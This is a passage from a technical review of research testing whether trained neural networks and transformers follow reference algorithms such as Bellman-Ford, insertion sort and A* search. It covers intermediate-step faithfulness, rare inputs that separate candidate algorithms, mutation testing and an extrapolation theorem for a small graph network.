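where d is the distance between two sets of predictions and h, G and M are the transformer, the generalising predictor and the memorising one. The result is 0 if the transformer coincides with G and 1 if it coincides with M. Networks that trained on few rules behaved like the memorising predictor, and networks that trained on many behaved like ridge regression. In between, they first resembled ridge regression and later drifted towards memorising.

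The researchers then modelled the transformer's prediction as a mixture, p·M + (1 − p)·G. They assumed that

log(p/(1 − p)) = γN^(1−α)·ΔL − ΔC

Here N is the amount of training, ΔL is how much better M predicts the training data than G does, and ΔC is a penalty for M's greater complexity, estimated by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. Early in training the penalty outweighs M's advantage on the training data, which favors the simpler predictor, G, but that advantage grows as training continues. Only three numbers had to be fitted: α, γ and an exponent inside ΔC. Once they were fitted to some combinations of training time and number of rules, the model also predicted the transformers' outputs for others. Across the linear regression experiments, it explained an average of 97% of the variation in those outputs.

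Such a good fit from three free numbers is good evidence that a mixture describes what these transformers output on the kind of sequences they trained on. But Wurgaft and colleagues did not use the networks' weights, and the fit does not establish that a network calculates two answers and averages them. A single procedure could also give intermediate predictions, for instance by assuming that the rule is probably near one of the familiar ones but not exactly equal to it. Distinguishing between these possibilities would require looking inside the network or intervening on it. The mixture also does not settle the older dispute, since ridge regression can be computed by gradient descent, by Newton's method or directly from the formula.

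With more candidates, it can again be hard to tell which one the network resembles, because some rarely differ. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) compared transformers with four predictors on Markov chains, sequences in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. Two predictors memorise the training chains and two generalise. In each pair, one uses the frequencies of single symbols and the other uses the frequencies of pairs of neighbouring symbols. During training, the network's error stayed near one predictor's error for a while, then moved towards another's. But when there were many training chains, the network resembled both single-symbol predictors at once, because both gave every symbol nearly the same probability.

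### Large language models

All these transformers were trained specifically on the tasks in question, while a large language model learns from ordinary text. Fu and colleagues describe two 2023 papers that disagree about large language models. In one, Dai and colleagues concluded from language tasks that a model given examples in its prompt behaves like a model that has trained on those examples by gradient descent. The other, *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argued that real language models do not learn from their prompts in this way. In 2024, *From Words to Numbers* still described the question as a matter of debate.

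The regression experiments show that attention can support gradient-like learning and that training on regression sometimes produces it, but they cannot settle which method a transformer resembles when its prompt contains, for example, a few labelled film reviews. Such a prompt has no known w to recover and no least-squares answer to compare with. *From Words to Numbers* notes that for tasks such as judging whether a text is positive or negative, it is unclear how much models learn from the examples. If a model can already do the task and uses the examples only to identify it, its predictions may not resemble those of any method that fits a rule to the examples.

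## Do the intermediate steps match when the final answers do?

Researchers know a textbook algorithm's state at every step, so they can compare its intermediate states with a network's, as well as its final answers. Several studies have done this and found that networks often reach the right answer without going through the expected steps. It is harder to tell whether such a network has learned a different algorithm.

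### How to compare steps

The most direct measure is hint accuracy. At each step, the network's hint decoder predicts the reference algorithm's next state from the node vectors, and the researcher measures how much of the prediction is right. The score needs a baseline, because most of the state usually stays the same from one step to the next. In insertion sort, for example, each item points to the one before it in the current order, and moving one item changes at most three of these pointers. In a list of 64 items, copying the true previous state would therefore get at least 61 pointers right, or 95%.

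Researchers can also check whether the final answer is available early by passing the vectors from an intermediate step through the output decoder, which the network normally uses only at the end. If the decoded answer is correct long before the reference algorithm could have found it, the network probably computed it a different way.

Some networks write out a text trace of their steps. A program called a verifier can carry out these steps in order and check that the algorithm's rules allow each one. The usual score is the share of traces with no illegal steps. This score is stricter for longer traces, just as counting only fully correct graphs is stricter for larger graphs.

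### Lists sorted too early

In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) trained the CLRS benchmark's standard network on insertion sort and applied the first two measures to it. During training, the error on the final answers fell quickly while the error on the hints stayed high. Hint accuracy was low throughout the 15 steps insertion sort needs to sort 16 numbers.

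The researchers then decoded the network's vectors early for 64 such lists. The decoded output was sorted for 5 lists at step 2, 13 at step 3, 32 at step 4 and 52 at step 10. Insertion sort finished 5 of the lists at step 14 and the other 59 at step 15.

Insertion sort has to finish this late because it places one more item at each step and reaches the 16th only at step 15. It can finish at step 14 only if the last item is the largest, which is true of about 4 random lists in 64. After four steps it has placed the first five items and has not processed the other 11. The chance that the whole list is in order by then is about 1 in 170 billion, but the network's vectors already gave the sorted order for half the lists.

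This is strong evidence that the network did not work through the list one item at a time. A simple parallel method could explain the result. The benchmark represents a sorted list as pointers from each item to the next smaller one. In the list 5, 2, 4, 3, 1, for example, the 5 points to the 4 and the 4 points to the 3. Every node receives messages from all the others, so each could find the largest value below its own at the same time, without moving any items.

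Mylonas and Spyropoulos call the network's behavior "rush-to-output" and note that it does not identify the method the network uses. They also applied the output decoder at steps where the network does not normally use it. This decoder scores every pair of items and picks the best partner for each, so it may have done part of the sorting itself. Their plot of training errors covers only 1,000 steps, while other studies of the benchmark train for 10,000, so the error on the hints might have fallen later.

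### Do networks need the hints?

A network may ignore its hints because it can do well without them. In *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks*, Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues (2022) trained three types of network on all 30 algorithms in the benchmark. On the out-of-distribution tests, all three averaged higher scores without hints. A standard message-passing network averaged 60% without hints and 51% with them, and hints improved its score on only 8 of the 30 algorithms.

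Without hints, nothing in the training examples indicates which sorting algorithm produced them. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, trained a network this way, decoded its pointers at each step on lists of 64 items, and counted how many already matched its final answer. Almost all of them did after the first few steps.

A network trained with insertion sort's hints kept some of the algorithm's sequential order. But it had difficulty relating the pointers it predicted as hints to the ones it gave as output, even though insertion sort's last hint is the sorted order itself. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova suggest that such a network may predict the hints as a separate task. Their result for training with hints looks less extreme than the early sorting that Mylonas and Spyropoulos found. The two results are hard to compare, because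 the first study counted single pointers that matched the network's own final answer, right or wrong, while the second counted whole lists in the correct order.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova also gave an improved hint-free network as many steps as insertion sort, bubble sort, quicksort or heapsort would take, and it scored between 89.7% and 91.1% each time. If the network needed to carry out one of these algorithms step by step, the number of steps should have mattered more.

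Hints can still be useful if training uses them differently. In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation*, Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues (2023) argue that ordinary hints add little to final accuracy because the network receives the original problem again at every step, so it need not rely on its last intermediate state. Their method trains the network to produce similar vectors for inputs on which the algorithm's next step is the same. For example, bubble sort begins by swapping 2 and 1 in both [2, 1, 3] and [2, 1, 5, 3].

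In Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's comparison, this method raised the score from 75% to 93% for insertion sort and from 32% to 95% for heapsort. Their own best hint-free network, trained to give similar vectors to lists with the same relative order, scored higher still, at 98.7%. On Bellman-Ford, however, a network trained with ordinary hints scored higher (96.7%) than either the standard network without hints (93.3%) or the improved one (95.3%).

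### Accuracy and faithfulness

If more accurate networks also followed the algorithm more closely, a high agreement score would be some evidence of faithfulness. Saldyt and Kambhampati tested this with graph attention networks, in which each node takes a weighted average of its neighbours' messages. They trained at least 128 networks on each algorithm to see how much the results varied, and also trained networks without hints. On larger graphs, the average accuracy was:

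| Algorithm | With hints | Without hints |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| Bellman-Ford | 86.6% | 90.1% |
| Depth-first search | 11.8% | 16.5% |

The best runs with and without hints differed by less than half a percentage point for each algorithm, which suggests that these networks did not need the hints. Average scores were lower with hints, but those runs included several training settings, some of which lowered the scores, so the averages are weak evidence that hints are harmful.

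Saldyt and Kambhampati measured faithfulness by hint accuracy and by whether the attention weights selected the neighbours that the algorithm would select. On breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford, the predicted hints were accurate only in the early steps. The attention weights somewhat matched the algorithm's selections at first and then diverged from them. Neither measure was strongly related to the accuracy of the final answers, so a network that gets more pointers right is not necessarily more faithful.

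Some decay is expected, because the networks work from their own predicted hints and early mistakes can carry over into later steps. But if the networks depended on those hints, the final pointers should have become less accurate too. Most of the pointers were right, so the networks must have had the information they needed in some other form.

For Bellman-Ford, Saldyt and Kambhampati suspected that part of the calculation happens in the output decoder. In this type of network, edge weights affect how much attention a node gives each neighbour but are not included in the messages, so the network has no obvious place to add up distances as it runs. The decoder does receive the edge weights. Adding edge information to the node vectors raised average accuracy from 86.6% to 90.7%, which is consistent with their suspicion but doesn't confirm it. The best run barely improved.

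Saldyt and Kambhampati set a network's weights by hand to show that the architecture can run Bellman-Ford exactly. The network used only about 500 weights and four numbers per node: its distance, whether the search has reached it, its predecessor and its label. But when they trained such hand-built networks further, average accuracy dropped to 81% in one experiment and 82% in another. So ordinary training can move a network away from a faithful solution even when it starts with one.

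### When a mismatch is misleading

Low hint accuracy may come from the hint decoder. Saldyt and Kambhampati raise this possibility for breadth-first search, where the final pointers were nearly perfect even though the predicted hints soon went wrong. The network may well have kept track of which nodes it had reached, but in a form that the decoder could not convert into hints. Researchers could check by training a new decoder on the finished network's vectors. If the new decoder succeeded, it would show that the information was present, but researchers would need interventions to find out whether the network used it.

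A network can also go through the right states at a different pace. The version of Bellman-Ford described earlier updates all the nodes at once. The textbook version takes the edges one at a time and uses each new distance immediately. On the earlier five-node graph, it can take the roads in the order S to B, S to A, B to A, A to C, B to C and C to D. All the distances are then final after one round, instead of four:

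| After round 1 | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nodes at once | 4 | 1 | ∞ | ∞ |
| One edge at a time | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |

Three of these four distances count as errors when the textbook algorithm is scored step by step against the parallel trace, even though the algorithm is correct. A low score of this kind therefore rules out only one particular schedule, and the network may still have learned the algorithm.

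A fair comparison should allow for differences in pace, but it can't accept just any correspondence. Buller's requirement that states and transitions match one to one is useful here. Suppose a sorting network completed four insertions per round. After each round, it would have a sorted front section and an untouched remainder, as insertion sort does after every fourth step, so it could reasonably be called a faster insertion sort. A network that searches for every item's predecessor simultaneously has no such front section, so it is using a different method. Both networks finish early, so researchers would have to examine the partly sorted lists to tell them apart.

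Mismatches that no version of the algorithm could produce are the most informative. For example, a network that replaces a correct pointer after the node's distance is final has departed from Bellman-Ford. Neither a poor decoder nor a different schedule explains a wrong final pointer.

### Networks that have to follow the steps

A network can follow an algorithm's steps faithfully if its design leaves little room for alternatives. In *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024) allowed each node and edge only a small, fixed set of states between steps, and let each node use a message from only one neighbour at a time. The network stored distances separately and learned when to keep, move or add them, but used exact arithmetic for the addition itself.

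These networks were trained with hints on graphs of up to 16 nodes. They made no mistakes on graphs of up to 1,600 nodes for six problems, including breadth-first search and shortest paths by Dijkstra's algorithm. At 1,600 nodes, an ordinary pointer graph network got 84.5% of the shortest-path pointers right but got no graph entirely right. When Rodionov and Prokhorenkova removed the restriction to fixed states, their network did no better than ordinary ones.

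Because the states were fixed, there were only finitely many combinations of states and messages, so the researchers could list them all and confirm that each led to the correct next state. They also checked how the network chose between neighbours. Together these checks guarantee that the network follows the algorithm on a graph of any size, which an agreement score on a sample of graphs cannot do.

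Mylonas and Spyropoulos adapted this design to insertion sort. Their network arranges the items in a row and connects each only to its immediate neighbours. Every position has one of six roles, such as the left or right item in the current comparison. To insert the 3 into its place in 2, 4, 6, 3, 7, the network goes through these steps:

| List before the step | Items compared | Action |
|---|---|---|
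| 2 4 6 3 7 | 6 and 3 | Swap |
| 2 4 3 6 7 | 4 and 3 | Swap |
| 2 3 4 6 7 | 2 and 3 | Stop and go on to 7 |

The network receives the result of each comparison and has to learn when to swap and how the roles move. The position of the 7 is too far from the last comparison to receive its result directly, so an extra node collects information from the whole row and passes it to every position. After training on lists of 16 numbers, the network sorted every test list of 16, 64 and 128 numbers and got every role right at every step.

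The researchers then removed the part of the training that taught the extra node to recognise the end of an insertion. The network still received the correct roles and values for every training step, and the information it needed was still available to the extra node. But it sorted none of the test lists, even at length 16. This result shows that hints and fixed states may not be enough without further help from someone who already knows the algorithm. It doesn't show how close the network came, because one badly learned rule can spoil every list.

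Rodionov and Prokhorenkova also had trouble training without hints. They tried it only on breadth-first search, where their discrete networks never reached a perfect validation score. The best networks used their states to label the layers around the source. A network with k states mostly got the pointers in the first k layers right but made mistakes farther out. It behaved much like a faulty breadth-first search that can count only to k.

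### Written traces of A* search

Transformers can write out an algorithm's steps before giving an answer, so researchers can check the steps without decoding any vectors. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch to find routes through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The steps in their training data came from A*, a search algorithm that resembles Dijkstra's but gives priority to cells that seem close to the goal.

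A* keeps an open list of cells reached but not yet explored. It repeatedly takes the cell with the lowest total, which is the number of steps from the start plus the estimated number of steps to the goal. It then marks that cell as closed and adds its neighbours to the list. If a cell is 3 steps from the start and the goal is 4 columns and 2 rows away, its total is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9.

The researchers' verifier rejects a trace that contains a formatting error, enters a wall, skips to a cell that isn't next to the one just closed, or closes a cell that isn't on the open list. The trace must also reach the goal and lead to the route in the transformer's answer. But the listed rules don't require the search to close the cell with the lowest total, the rule that distinguishes A* from other searches. A trace of a breadth-first search could therefore pass.

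One transformer trained on 500,000 mazes without loops, which a method called Wilson's algorithm had generated. Another trained on 500,000 grids with randomly placed walls. Valmeekam and colleagues tested both on 1,000 mazes of each of five types and counted a route as valid if it reached the goal legally, even if it wasn't the shortest. The "invalid traces" columns give the share of valid routes that came with an invalid trace:

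| Test mazes | Wilson-trained: valid routes | Invalid traces | Random-wall-trained: valid routes | Invalid traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 79.9% | 2.3% | 40.8% | 11.0% |
| Kruskal (no loops) | 83.2% | 2.8% | 44.6% | 7.0% |
| Depth-first (no loops) | 54.0% | 8.0% | 19.9% | 14.6% |
| Caves | 0.0% | – | 62.1% | 14.8% |
| Random walls | 0.0% | – | 56.2% | 18.9% |

Most valid routes therefore came with valid traces, but a substantial minority did not. In a separate experiment, invalid traces were more common for longer searches. A transformer was trained on traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens, the units of text it reads and writes. Among its valid routes, 12% had invalid traces when the search was in this range, and 48% did when it took 4,000 to 4,500 tokens. The share of mazes it solved fell from 68% to 16%.

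The 48% may reflect a low error rate per operation. Each operation takes five tokens, so a trace of 4,250 tokens has about 850 operations. If errors were independent, one error in every 1,300 operations would be enough to make 48% of such traces invalid. An error made while exploring a dead end need not affect the route, so a transformer could use its trace to find a valid route even when the trace is invalid.

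In another kind of error, which is harder to dismiss, the Wilson-trained transformer wrote a trace that broke none of the search rules but then gave a different route from the one the trace led to. This happened in 8% of all its answers.

Valmeekam and colleagues also trained transformers on swapped traces, where each maze kept its correct route but the trace before it came from a different maze. On Wilson mazes, the transformer trained this way found valid routes 83.3% of the time, compared with 79.9% after training on correct traces and 10.0% after training on routes alone. For the transformers trained on random walls, swapping raised the score from 56.2% to 89.1% on random walls and from 62.1% to 95.4% on caves. Swapped traces also gave better results on all five types of maze in a second pair of training runs with different random starting weights.

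None of the traces these transformers wrote was valid for its maze. The transformers must have computed the route from the maze itself, because a trace of an unrelated search contains no useful information about the route. It is less clear why irrelevant traces help so much more than no traces. Writing a trace may give the transformer extra computation for finding the route, whatever the trace contains. The researchers suggest that consistency matters, since mixtures of correct and swapped traces gave lower accuracy than either kind alone.

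In one case, further training by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a reward, made valid routes less likely to come with valid traces. The transformer trained on correct traces for random walls improved from 56.2% to 89.1% valid routes on such mazes, but the share of valid routes with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The extra routes do not fully explain the fall, because the share of all answers with a valid trace also dropped, from 40% to 33% on average over the five types of maze. The Wilson-trained transformer's traces, however, became slightly more reliable on Wilson mazes.

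The advantage of swapped traces also disappeared in a larger model. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a language model that had already learned from a large body of text, on 50,000 Wilson mazes. Its share of valid routes was:

| Training | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routes only | 99.7% | 98.5% | 78.2% | 61.5% | 0.2% |
| Correct traces | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.3% | 53.4% | 6.0% |
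| Swapped traces | 98.0% | 98.2% | 76.6% | 38.1% | 0.7% |

The model trained on correct traces did better than the one trained on swapped traces on all five types of maze, although the researchers describe these results as largely consistent with the earlier ones. On four of the five, the model trained on swapped traces also did worse than the one trained without traces. On the three types without loops, every valid route from the model trained on correct traces came with a valid trace. The content of the traces seems to have mattered here, especially on the depth-first mazes.

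*Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from the same research group, argues that people should not treat the text a model writes before its answer as a record of its reasoning. It accepts that such text may sometimes be meaningful but says that users cannot rely on it. The swapped traces support the claim that a written trace need not be the computation that produces the answer, but they do not establish that a transformer trained on correct traces ignores what it writes. Researchers could test this by replacing part of its trace with steps from another maze and seeing whether the route changes.

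## Which inputs separate the candidates, and can a small set be enough?

To compare a network's steps with an algorithm's, researchers need the network's internal vectors or a written trace. If they have only the final answers, they depend on discriminating inputs, those on which the candidates' answers differ. In many tasks these inputs are so rare that they hardly affect an average score.

### Long carries in addition

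In column addition, two digits that sum to 10 or more send a carry to the next column on the left. Two digits that sum to 9 send a carry only if they receive one. A carry can therefore pass through a run of columns that each sum to 9, as in 55555 + 44446 = 100001.

Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 45 sum to 10 or more and 10 sum to 9. The probability that a carry starts in the units column and passes through the next four columns is 0.45 × 0.1⁴, or about 1 in 22,000. Suppose a faulty variant adds correctly except that its carries can pass through only a limited number of nines. On random five-digit problems, it would do this well:

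| Most nines a carry can pass through | Wrong answers | Problems needed for a 95% chance of seeing an error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.4% | 16 |
| 1 | 1.35% | 220 |
| 2 | 0.09% | 3,300 |
| 3 | 0.0045% | 67,000 |

A test of 1,000 random problems would expose the first two variants and almost certainly miss the last.

*Understanding Addition in Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) describes a one-layer transformer that behaves much like the second variant. It writes its answer from left to right, so it has to compute carries from columns it has not reached yet. For each middle digit of the answer, it uses only that column and the two to its right. This is enough for 45 + 55, but not for 445 + 555, where the carry passes through two nines. Quirke and Barez predicted this failure from their analysis of the network and then confirmed it by experiment.

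A few well-chosen problems can separate the first two variants from correct addition and from each other:

| Problem | Correct | Carries pass through no nines | Carries pass through one nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 045 + 046 | 0091 | 0091 | 0091 |
| 045 + 055 | 0100 | 0000 | 0100 |
| 555 + 446 | 1001 | 0901 | 0001 |

Only the last problem gives three different answers. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) gives 0901 as the one-layer network's answer to this problem, which would fit the first variant. But it also reports 99% accuracy for the network, which fits the second variant much better. The 0901 may be only a schematic example.

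Scoring each kind of problem separately can still hide a failure if the groups are too broad. Quirke and Barez measured the training loss separately for problems with no carries, with ordinary carries, and with carries that pass through a nine. The last group had the lowest loss, although it contained all the long carries that the network could not handle. They considered these figures uninformative because the groups differed so much in size. The last group also mixes easy and hard cases. Of random five-digit problems in which a carry passes through at least one nine, only 8% have a carry that passes through two or more.

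Neither training the one-layer network on more long carries nor adding attention heads lowered its loss. Quirke, Neo and Barez solved the problem by adding a second layer and enriching 60% of the training examples with rare cases. They trained 46 networks, mostly with two or three layers, and tested each on a million problems. Twenty-nine made fewer than ten errors.

A test of a million random problems is demanding for five-digit numbers, because in about 45 of them a carry passes through four nines. For ten-digit numbers, a carry through nine nines occurs only once in about 2.2 billion random problems, so a random test would almost never include one. The researchers report that their accurate networks also solve such cases, including 5555555555 + 4444444448.

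### Sentences that share their words

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that networks were using shortcuts, such as assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. In the training examples of MNLI, a standard data set, this shortcut was right 2,158 times and wrong 261 times. In 133 of those 261 cases, only the first sentence contained a negation, so a network could have handled them with a second shortcut.

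The researchers built a test set called HANS around three such shortcuts. For each shortcut, they wrote five sentence templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 examples from each template. For example, "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctors". They chose nouns and verbs that made sense in either order, so that a network couldn't reject the second sentence for being implausible.

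BERT, one of the best language models of the time, was almost always right on examples where the shortcuts gave the correct answer. When the subject and object were swapped, it scored 0%. An average over all of HANS would have hidden this, because a system that always answers "implies" gets half the examples right, the same as random guessing.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) then trained 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, varying only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test, and pairs of copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. On the examples with subject and object swapped, their scores ranged from 0% to 66%. Since guessing would score 50%, even the best copy had not reliably learned that word order matters.

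The copies may have learned two different kinds of solution. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later researchers found that the copies that did relatively well on reordered sentences and those that failed were in separate basins, regions of low training error in the space of possible weights. The standard test did not reveal this difference.

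### Legal turns through Manhattan

Rare cases are even easier to miss when a test accepts many answers. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four in which the players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A program that ignores the state of the board and picks one of the seven columns at random makes only legal moves until a column fills up. On a board with 1,000 rows, it makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

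Researchers can test whether a network keeps track of the board by comparing longer sequences of moves. Suppose the board has six rows, and column 3 holds two discs in one position and four in another. All seven columns are open in both positions. Dropping three more discs into column 3 is legal in the first position but not in the second. If every other column has room for three more discs, this is the only one of the 343 three-move sequences that separates the positions.

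The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a classic result about machines with a finite number of states, guarantees that for any two states that are really different, some sequence distinguishes them. Vafa and colleagues used it to design two tests. One checks whether histories that lead to the same state allow the same continuations, and the other checks whether histories that lead to different states allow different ones.

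They applied the tests to transformers trained on turn-by-turn routes through Manhattan. Some of the training routes were shortest paths, some were shortest paths on a map with slightly altered distances, and others were random walks. The first of the two tests gives a score from 0 to 1, shown here as "same-state score". In the last column, the researchers replaced 10% of the turns with random legal ones:

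| Training routes | Legal next turns | Same-state score | Valid routes | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | almost 100% | 0.10 | 99% | 8% |
| Nearly shortest | almost 100% | 0.05 | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | almost 100% | 0.50 | 99% | 100% |

Vafa and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the street map from the routes that the random-walk network produced. The reconstructed map contained impossible streets and flyovers, and they concluded that the network had come nowhere near recovering the real map.

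Later work on the internals of the same network contradicts that conclusion. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) could read the taxi's current position from the network's internal vectors with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. When they replaced the stored position with a different intersection, the network usually chose the correct turn for that intersection. They found that the network had an accurate map but sometimes lost track of the taxi's position.

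This happened especially when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such states made up 0.1% of the states on routes like those in the training data, but 5.4% of the states in the test used to reconstruct the map. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the network's record of the taxi's correct position, the share of test rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, eliminating about two-thirds of the failures.

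The difficult routes separated the network from a perfect navigator. But a network with a wrong map and one that loses its place on a correct map both make illegal turns on these routes, so the failures alone could not show which explanation was right. The same-state test had a similar problem. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, with both routes in each pair leading to the same intersection. The network had located both routes correctly in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test.

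The original conclusion still looks reasonable for the other two networks. The researchers could read the position with at least 90% accuracy for only 13% of intersections in the network trained on shortest paths, and for only 17% in the one trained on nearly shortest paths.

### When the question has to change

Some pairs of candidates give the same answers on every input to the original task. For example, Johannes Kepler described planets as moving along ellipses, and Isaac Newton later derived the same motion from a law of gravity. If the only force on each planet is the pull of its sun, the two theories predict the same positions.

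Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated orbits of this kind. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. To test whether it had learned Newton's theory, they trained it further to predict the force on each planet, giving it only a small share of the true forces as examples.

The predicted forces were poor. The formula that best fitted them was different in each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the five formulas did not involve distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

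This is good evidence that the transformer did not readily apply Newton's law to a new task. It is weaker evidence about how the original network predicted orbits, because the further training changed its weights and a network may contain information that it does not easily reuse.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute part of the failure to the way the network received its data. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 symbols with no built-in order, and the network had learned only a blurred map of space from them. Calculating a force requires an accurate distance, which is hard to get from such a map.

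When Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers as coordinates and added noise to the training data, their transformers learned to fit ellipses. Transformers that could see only the most recent positions learned to represent forces instead. A researcher could not tell from accurate orbit predictions alone which method had produced them.

### Building a test set

The simplest way to find inputs that separate the candidates is to run the candidates on many random inputs and keep those on which they disagree. This doesn't involve the network, so it usually takes little compute. But random search would take about 22,000 tries on average to find a five-digit addition problem whose carry passes through four columns that each sum to 9. It is much faster to construct one by choosing one of the 45 pairs of units digits that produce a carry and, for each of the other four columns, one of the ten pairs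 that sum to 9. These choices give all 45 × 10⁴ = 450,000 such problems.

The right way to construct inputs depends on the candidates. Near ties separate Bellman-Ford from Decay-Ford, long paths expose a network that fails at large distances, and ill-conditioned data separate gradient descent from least squares.

Scores on constructed inputs do not measure everyday accuracy, so it is best to report a separate score for each group, or stratum. Suppose a network handles carries that pass through at most one nine and fails on all the others. It scores 67% on a test with equal numbers of problems whose longest carry passes through no nines, one nine, and two or more. Weighting the groups by their frequency in random five-digit problems (82.6%, 16.0% and 1.35%) gives 98.65%. Both numbers are correct, but only the separate scores of 100%, 100% and 0% reveal the fault.

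In *Hints on Test Data Selection* (1978), Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward proposed checking whether a set of software tests is good enough by making many copies of the program, each with one small change, and running the tests on all of them. These copies are called mutants. A test "kills" a mutant if the mutant's output differs from the original program's. If a mutant survives every test, the tests may be too weak to detect that fault.

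The faulty variants of Bellman-Ford are mutants of this kind, so researchers can check their test graphs before they run the network. For example, if every node has only one incoming road, Greedy-Ford and Decay-Ford return the same pointers as the correct algorithm, so a test made up of such graphs would detect neither. Unlike ordinary mutation testing, identifying an algorithm also requires a test set that separates the faulty variants from each other, which means checking six pairs for four candidates.

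Some mutants survive because they are equivalent to the original program, so no input can kill them. For example, a version of Bellman-Ford that doubles every weight always returns the correct pointers. Other mutants match the original only on the test inputs. A version that caps distances at 1 makes no errors on graphs where every distance is less than 1. No general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent, so researchers may not know whether to keep searching for an input that kills a surviving mutant.

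DeMillo and colleagues assumed that competent programmers write nearly correct programs, and therefore that small changes are a good guide to likely faults. Training does not guarantee this, because a network may have learned something that is not a small change to the reference algorithm.

A small test set is enough to tell apart a finite list of deterministic candidates if no two are equivalent. All k candidates start in one group. As long as a group contains at least two candidates, some input gives two of them different outputs and splits the group. Each such input adds at least one group, so k − 1 inputs are enough to put every candidate in its own group. Four candidates, for example, need at most three inputs. The test set can identify the network's algorithm only if that algorithm is on the list.

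### Eight graphs for a five-number network

For a sufficiently simple network, a few inputs can be enough even without a finite list. *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, a 2025 paper by Nerem, Chen and colleagues, proves this for a network that performs one round of updates and has only five adjustable numbers, p, q, r, s and t:

new d(v) = σ( r · min over u of σ( p·d(u) + q·w(u,v) + s ) + t )

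Here σ replaces negative numbers with 0, and u ranges over v's neighbours and v itself, with w(v,v) = 0. Nodes the search has not yet reached have distance β, which is larger than the sum of all the edge weights. If p = q = r = 1 and s = t = 0, the formula is exactly one round of Bellman-Ford. Other settings also work, such as p = q = 2, r = ½ and s = t = 0.

The eight training graphs are paths with one or two edges. Four have a single edge, of length 2, 4, 6 or 8, and the search has reached only the source. The other four have a first edge of length 10, 12, 14 or 16 and a second edge of length 0, and the search has already reached the middle node.

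Let D(v) be the correct distance after one round, and let ε be any number between 0 and 1. The theorem states that if the network's error is below ε/20 at every node of the eight graphs, then at every node of every graph

(1 − ε)·D(v) − ε ≤ new d(v) ≤ (1 + ε)·D(v) + ε

The graph can be any size, as long as its weights are not negative and add up to less than β. With ε = 0.1, errors below 0.005 on the eight paths guarantee that the network will output a number between 44.9 and 55.1 when the correct distance is 50.

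The proof depends on how few shapes the formula can take. On a single edge of length a, the end node has two options. The route from the source gives q·a + s, and keeping its old distance gives p·β + s, which is the same for all four graphs. The correct answers are 2, 4, 6 and 8, so the network can use the second option on at most one graph, since otherwise it would give the same output for two different answers. For the same reason, the inner σ can return 0 on at most one of the remaining three. On at least two graphs, therefore, the output is

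r·q·a + (r·s + t)

This is a straight line in a that must pass close to two points where the output equals a, so its slope r·q must be close to 1 and its constant r·s + t close to 0. The same reasoning applies to the four longer paths and shows that r·p is close to 1, because there the length a reaches the last node as a stored distance instead of an edge weight.

Finally, r cannot be negative. If it were, p and q would be negative too, and the minimum would always select the unreached node's huge distance β, giving the same output on all four single edges. With r positive, the formula can only be an approximate Bellman-Ford step.

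The same paths rule out two faulty variants. Greedy-Ford ignores stored distances, so p = 0, and it gives the same output on all four longer paths. Decay-Ford with c = 0.9 has r·p = 0.9 and returns 9 instead of 10 on the first of these. The theorem also excludes every other faulty setting of the five numbers, including ones nobody has thought of. But it does not apply to a version of Bellman-Ford that caps stored distances, because the five-number network cannot represent one.

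### Larger networks

A larger network can fit the eight graphs and still be wrong elsewhere. For example, it could calculate each message as

d(u) + w(u,v) + σ( w(u,v) − 20 )

No edge in the eight graphs is longer than 16, so the last term is always 0 and the network answers correctly on all of them. But it would treat an edge of length 30 as if it had length 40. More test graphs could expose this fault, but a network with enough spare parameters could have another outside the range they cover.

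Nerem and colleagues rule out such extra terms with a penalty on the number of parameters that are not zero. Their second theorem covers networks with L layers, trained to carry out K rounds of Bellman-Ford, where L is at least K. Each layer contains two small networks, one for messages and one for updates, with m layers each. Training minimises

average error + η × (number of non-zero parameters)

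The training set must include a particular collection of small graphs, mostly paths with K + 1 edges on which at most two edges have a positive weight. Let M be the number of reachable nodes in the whole training set, and let

P = mL + mK + K

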